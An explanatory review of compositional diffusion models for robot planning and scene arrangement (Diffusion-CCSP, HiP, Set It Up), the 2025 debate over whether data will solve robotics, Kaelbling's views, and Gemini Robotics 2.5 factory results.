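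Handwritten rules supplied the labels for relations such as "close to". Two objects counted as close if the distance between them was less than the width of the wider one. The experiments show that the models can learn such rules, but not that they can learn what people mean by "close" at a dinner table, which depends on the context. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that learning that meaning would require human annotations, which are expensive.

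Diffusion-CCSP does not guarantee that its samples are valid, so a simulator or another program has to check them. In 4,000 attempts at the rectangle task, the constraints that failed most often were generally those that only a small area satisfies. These constraints also tended to have fewer training examples, since random layouts seldom satisfy them, so the failures may come from the lack of examples as well as from the small area.

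Zewe writes that the researchers demonstrated the method with a real robot, but the paper describes only simulated experiments, and Yang and colleagues' project page does not mention a real-robot run. The researchers expected geometric constraints to transfer easily from simulation, because whether two objects overlap does not depend on the robot, but they did not report testing this.

### Averaging incompatible solutions

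Composition can also average pieces that suit different routes, and Mishra and colleagues designed their guided search to address this weakness. The averaging can occur even when each model is accurate, because each piece has several good solutions and the models may produce ones that do not fit together.

The search changes the denoising in two ways. At each step, the program removes some noise, puts it back and removes it again, up to 50 times for the longest plans, so that information from the goal can spread through the overlapping pieces. It also ranks the unfinished plans by how smoothly the model's predictions change when it adds noise back to each piece, since abrupt changes suggest an improbable movement. It then keeps the best fifth and refills the batch from them.

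The evaluation used six simulated tasks that took four to seven actions, with 50 trials each. Plain composition succeeded in 5 percent of trials on average. Repeated denoising alone raised this to 10 percent, and adding the ranking raised it to 52 percent. With both, success ranged from 84 percent on a four-action task to 18 percent on a seven-action task. An earlier composition method that was given the correct sequence of actions and had a separate model for each skill averaged 73 percent, so the paper's claim to match "oracle" performance is too generous for these six tasks.

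The difference also shows how much a planner can help, since fixing the sequence of actions leaves fewer incompatible choices. Mishra and colleagues list Diffusion-CCSP among the methods that avoid the averaging problem, because its constraint graph already settles part of the solution. Its graphs are also less like chains. In a packing problem, every pair of objects shares a constraint, so the position of one object can affect all the others in a single denoising step.

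A bowl that must be close to B can still stand on either side of it, and if other constraints pull the bowl equally to the left and right, the pulls may average out and leave it on top of B. Yang and colleagues found that constraints with separate satisfying regions, including "close to", were harder to satisfy, which is consistent with this averaging. Many random starts make it more likely that some samples settle on one side, and the final check discards arrangements that overlap. For Diffusion-CCSP, averaging therefore mainly means extra calls to the solver. Guided search might reduce the number of calls by dropping bad candidates before denoising is finished, but Mishra and colleagues did not try it on packing problems like these.

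## The general case for combining small models, 2024 to 2026

Diffusion-CCSP has a separate model for each type of constraint and recombines them for each problem. In their position paper *Compositional Generative Modeling: A Single Model is Not All You Need*, Du and Kaelbling (2024) argue that researchers should build large generative systems of all kinds this way, including those for images, video and language. Each model would learn the probabilities of a few variables, and multiplying the models together would describe all the variables at once.

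### Fewer combinations to learn

Suppose four variables describe a laid table, and each can take ten values: the colour of the tablecloth (A), the kind of food (B), the position of a cup (C) and the position of its saucer (D). Together they have 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations, and the data that a single model needs grows roughly with that number. If colour and food depend on nothing else, the distribution factors as

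*p*(A, B, C, D) = *p*(A) *p*(B) *p*(C, D).

The three smaller models have to cover only 10 + 10 + 100 = 120 values. Together they can also produce a blue cloth with soup, even if no training example contains both.

Separating the cup from the saucer would lower the number to 40, but the saucer could then land anywhere on the table. Du and Kaelbling point out that even an inexact factorisation can beat a single model when data are scarce, because it leaves fewer possible distributions to choose from. This advantage shrinks as the data grow, while the error from the inexact factorisation remains.

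They tested the idea on movement through a simulated maze, where the next state depends only on the current state and the action. One Diffuser model learned whole trajectories and another learned pieces of eight time steps. With very few training episodes, each about 10,000 time steps long, the second model simulated movement from new starting points more accurately. It also needed fewer training iterations. The researchers knew the right structure in advance, so the experiment measures how much knowing it helps but doesn't test how easily someone could find it.

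Du and Kaelbling also cite Diffuser and Diffusion-CCSP as examples of how combining models can solve new problems without new training.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Five copies of GPT-3.5 that read one another's answers scored 58.0 percent on a mathematics test, and the larger GPT-4 scored 55.0, but each figure has an uncertainty of almost three points. Each copy was also a complete general model, so the system did not divide the variables among small models.

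Du and Kaelbling also write that small models are much easier to understand and monitor than a single large one, but they report no experiment on this. Someone who monitors each model separately could still miss a failure that arises only when the models are combined, such as the averaging of incompatible solutions.

According to the paper, people usually have to fix in advance how the models fit together, which limits the system to problems with that structure. Programs can sometimes discover components, such as the separate objects in a picture, from data, but accidental correlations can make them identify the wrong components. If every cup on the left of the training pictures happens to be red, a program may treat colour and position as one component.

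### The premises since 2024

Du and Kaelbling argued for their proposal by citing the weaknesses of large models at the time. They wrote that these models were poor at reasoning and that developers had already used most of the data on the Internet and reached the limits of their hardware.

Those judgements are out of date, because large models reason far better in late 2026 and have continued to improve with more computing power. In the abstract of an April 2026 seminar, *The Role of Rationality in Modern Robotics*, Kaelbling acknowledges that end-to-end approaches have had great success in many domains, but adds that their limits have begun to show.

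The argument for combining small models is strongest where data are scarce, and it doesn't depend on large models reasoning badly. Robotics data are still scarce because recordings that pair instructions and images with a robot's movements are expensive to collect. The contrast between large and small models matters less than the subtitle suggests, since a large model can be one of the parts. Du and Kaelbling allow for this, and two systems that Kaelbling co-authored, HiP and Set It Up, depend on it.

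### HiP: language, video and action

In *Compositional Foundation Models for Hierarchical Planning*, Ajay, Han and colleagues (2023) built HiP from a language model, a video model and an action model. Ajay, Han and Yilun Du conceived the framework. Kaelbling joined the research discussions, suggested comparisons and worked out the paper's structure.

Suppose a robot has to put several objects, including a computer mouse, into a box. The language model generates possible next steps in words, and a classifier uses the camera image to choose among them. If the mouse is already in the box, the classifier should reject "put the mouse in the box", which the language model rates as plausible because it doesn't receive the image. A diffusion model then generates a short video of the chosen step, and the action model infers the movement that leads from each frame to the next.

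The probability of a complete plan is the product

*p*(steps | instruction) × *p*(video | steps, image) × *p*(actions | video).

A good plan must therefore be plausible under all three models. Checking this exactly would require generating a video for every proposed step, so HiP approximates the check with the classifier. A second classifier steers the video's denoising towards sequences that the robot can carry out. Ajay and colleagues trained it to tell real videos from copies with shuffled frames. It can recognise events in the wrong order, but its training included no examples of, say, a hand passing through a block. HiP also lacks a separate geometric test like the one DiMSam uses to reject collisions.

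The division reduces the amount of robot data needed because the first two models can learn from text and video that contain no robots. The action model started from a network already trained on ordinary images. In two of the three test environments, training it on 1,000 labelled robot trajectories matched the accuracy of a model trained from scratch on 10,000.

All the tests took place in simulation. HiP completed 72.8 percent of block-painting and stacking tasks with new combinations of colours, and 75.4 percent of sorting tasks with new combinations of objects. SayCan, in which a language model chooses among ready-made skills, completed 62.8 and 66.9 percent. UniPi, which generates a video of the whole task without first writing the steps, completed 35.3 and 44.2 percent. In a simulated kitchen, HiP completed 83.5 percent of the subtasks and UniPi 73.4 percent, but the standard errors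 were above ten points, so the difference could be due to chance.

When the researchers supplied the correct steps, HiP's success rate on the sorting tasks rose from 75.4 to 92.3 percent. Wrong steps therefore accounted for about two thirds of the failures on those tasks, compared with only a quarter on the painting tasks.

The best end-to-end policy in the comparison also received the correct steps, but it completed less than 40 percent of the painting and sorting tasks. It learned from the same modest simulated data, so the result is weak evidence about how a policy trained on far more data would perform. HiP's video and action models were small stand-ins for the large pretrained models that Ajay and colleagues expected to become available.

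### Set It Up: relations first, positions second

Diffusion-CCSP needs someone to supply the constraints. In *Set It Up!*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2024) had a language model write them. A request such as "set up a dining table for two" doesn't mention forks or distances, so the language model first lists relations such as "the fork is left of the plate". Diffusion models then find positions that satisfy those relations.

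The first version covered study desks, dining tables and coffee tables. It had a library of 24 relations and required people to outline a program for each kind of scene. The extended journal version, also called *Set It Up* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2024), has 48 relations and has people describe the general strategy in structured English instead. A language model turns the description into a program outline, writes each function and checks it against five example scenes. If a function doesn't match the examples, the model revises the function's description and rewrites the code. Each function took 1.2 attempts on average.

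Running the finished program on a new request produces a constraint graph in which each relation has its own diffusion model. Unlike the networks in Diffusion-CCSP, these models are trained separately, so the program scales their scores to keep one relation from dominating the others. It then takes 20 Langevin steps at each noise level.

Xu and colleagues tested the later version on dining tables, bookshelves and bedrooms, with 5 training scenes and 15 test scenes for each. The first number in each cell below is the percentage of objects that stayed within the table, shelf or room without colliding. The second is the percentage of functional requirements met, such as cutlery within reach or an unobstructed door.

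| Method | Dining tables | Bookshelves | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model gives positions, no task description | 63.1 / 40.7 | 50.3 / 90.7 | 67.6 / 34.4 |
| Language model gives positions, with description | 82.1 / 67.7 | 53.5 / 90.2 | 68.3 / 37.4 |
| Single diffusion model | 22.7 / 21.8 | 86.8 / 31.2 | 17.0 / 25.5 |
| Relations listed directly, combined diffusion models | 45.2 / 67.3 | 87.0 / 93.2 | 57.7 / 60.3 |
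| Program written in one step, combined diffusion models | 53.3 / 70.8 | 90.0 / 93.5 | 45.6 / 78.2 |
| Full Set It Up | 94.0 / 89.1 | 98.1 / 94.4 | 93.8 / 91.5 |

The two rows above the last show ablations, versions of the system with one part simplified. They use the same diffusion models as the full version, but on dining tables they placed fewer objects properly than a language model that wrote coordinates directly. Their lists of relations were often incomplete, or contradictory and so impossible to satisfy. Most of the improvement on dining tables and in bedrooms therefore came from writing and checking the program in parts.

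Bookshelves showed the opposite pattern. Every method that used a language model met at least 90 percent of the functional requirements, because the main difficulty was deciding which objects belong together. But the language model alone left about half of the objects colliding or outside the shelves, and the diffusion models corrected most of these errors.

Fifteen graduate students also judged the scenes. The full system averaged 2.86 to 2.92 out of 3 for function and 1.87 to 1.95 out of 2 for appearance. On dining tables, the language model without a task description scored slightly higher for appearance than the full system (1.89 versus 1.87), but its tables were much less functional.

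The single diffusion model learned from 30,000 arrangements that each showed one relation, but only 15 complete scenes, and then had to produce complete scenes. Its poor scores therefore support composition only when complete examples are scarce. Language models have also improved since the comparison, and newer ones may place objects more accurately.

The remaining failures were mostly slight collisions in crowded scenes, where several relations restrict the same object. Xu and colleagues suggest that training the diffusion models together, as in Diffusion-CCSP, might help. Separate training makes it easier to add a relation, but it doesn't train the models to satisfy their relations jointly.

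In a demonstration, two real arms laid a buffet for six with more than 30 objects, using the dining-table program unchanged. The researchers added relations that kept each object within an arm's reach. They gave the system the objects' starting positions and used an ordinary motion planner to move the arms. Set It Up partly overcomes the limit of fixed structure by writing a new graph for each request, but people still supply the library of relations and the general strategy.

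### The debate of May 2025

Robotics researchers disagree about how much of this structure people should supply. At a conference in Atlanta in May 2025, six of them debated whether data will solve robotics. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued that it will.

Rus said that physical models work in controlled settings but their assumptions fail outside them. Her group records people cooking, including their gaze and fingertip pressure, so robots can learn what to do when an ingredient slips. She argued that no model from first principles can capture tasks such as folding laundry. Fang and colleagues gave a similar reason for using learned pushes in DiMSam, but they kept a planner.

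Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the number of demonstrations across tasks grew, the robot began to recover from mistakes, though no one had programmed it to. This directly challenges planning methods that require designers to anticipate each kind of action.

Kaelbling spoke on the other side with Aude Billard and Frank Park. "Data can show us patterns, but models give us understanding," she said, and she warned of systems that work until they suddenly fail. But Grassmann (2025), in *Will Data Solve Robotics?*, writes that the speakers defended assigned sides and moved towards their own opinions only later. In his account, Kaelbling described intelligence as a combination of prior knowledge and data and asked how to balance them. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published a written version of the debate, *Data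 will solve robotics and automation*, with the other five debaters as co-authors but not Kaelbling.

Grassmann also reports moderator Ken Goldberg's estimate that collecting enough data for a general robot model might take 100,000 years. The estimate extrapolates from the amount of data other kinds of large models needed, so it doesn't rule out building useful robots with much less data.

### Kaelbling's own position

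Kaelbling gave a fuller account of her views in a 2026 interview with Sciascia, *The role of rationality in modern robotics*. She objected to contrasting learning with reasoning, because a robot can reason with models it has learned. She favored building in basic regularities of the physical world and letting the robot learn the details, especially those of sensing and movement, an approach that DiMSam fits.

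Kaelbling also sees a place for policies, which are harder to learn and work in fewer situations than reasoning with a model of the world, but respond faster. She would therefore "compile" the results of reasoning into policies for routine behaviour and fast reactions, and keep reasoning for unusual cases.

Kaelbling judges a purely data-driven approach by how much data each new ability requires. If each one needs about as much as the last, the robot isn't really generalising. A robot that has learned reusable parts should be able to combine them into some new solutions. When it hasn't learned enough parts, she wants it to represent its uncertainty explicitly so that it can act cautiously or look for more information.

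Asked whether explicit beliefs and goals are the key to safer and more explainable robots, Kaelbling said she didn't know whether they were "the key" but thought they could help, because people can interpret and verify individual parts of such a system. In HiP, for example, a person can read the next step and watch the video before the robot moves, but the action model may still produce a different movement. Her answer is more cautious than the 2024 paper's claim about monitoring.

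These views match what she told Woods (2025) in *The Long Horizon of Robotics with MIT CSAIL Professor Leslie Kaelbling*. She doubted that one model or method would solve the whole problem and compared a robot's design to the human brain, whose parts work in different ways.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5

End-to-end learning has advanced quickly since the debate. In November 2026, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, an end-to-end policy that turns images and instructions into movements. The company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. According to a Chinese technology report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success rates rose by 30 to 100 percent relative to the earlier baseline, depending on the type of task. The model closed a toolbox in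 93 percent of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52 percent, while the baseline had always failed at both.

Neither DiMSam nor Set It Up has shown anything like this range on real robots. Handwritten models are also weakest on contact, cloth and liquids, so these results support Rus and Tedrake's argument.

The best-known result comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. 宋 (2026) reports in the news article *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that a humanoid robot succeeded 96 percent of the time at taking metal brackets from bins in the order the line required and placing them in the right containers. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many trials there were or how long they took. If the figure applies to each bracket and failures are independent, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake about 66 percent of the time (0.96¹⁰).

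The developers divided even this job between two models. Gemini Robotics ER kept track of the workflow, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a version of Gemini Robotics ER that helps robots switch between tasks, verify success and suggest corrections. In tests of finding the right moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, this smaller, specialised model came close to the performance of much larger models while using a fraction of the computing power.

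The trial involved much less planning than DiMSam's microwave tasks because the production line determined the order of the brackets. Its success is good evidence that learned movement and learned tracking of a known procedure work, but the trial didn't test the search for a new plan skeleton.

Apptronik, which makes the robot, said that a few more weeks of training had improved the model considerably and that performance fell only slightly on the real line. Kaelbling's test would be whether the next factory task needs another few weeks of training or much less, which results from a single task cannot show.
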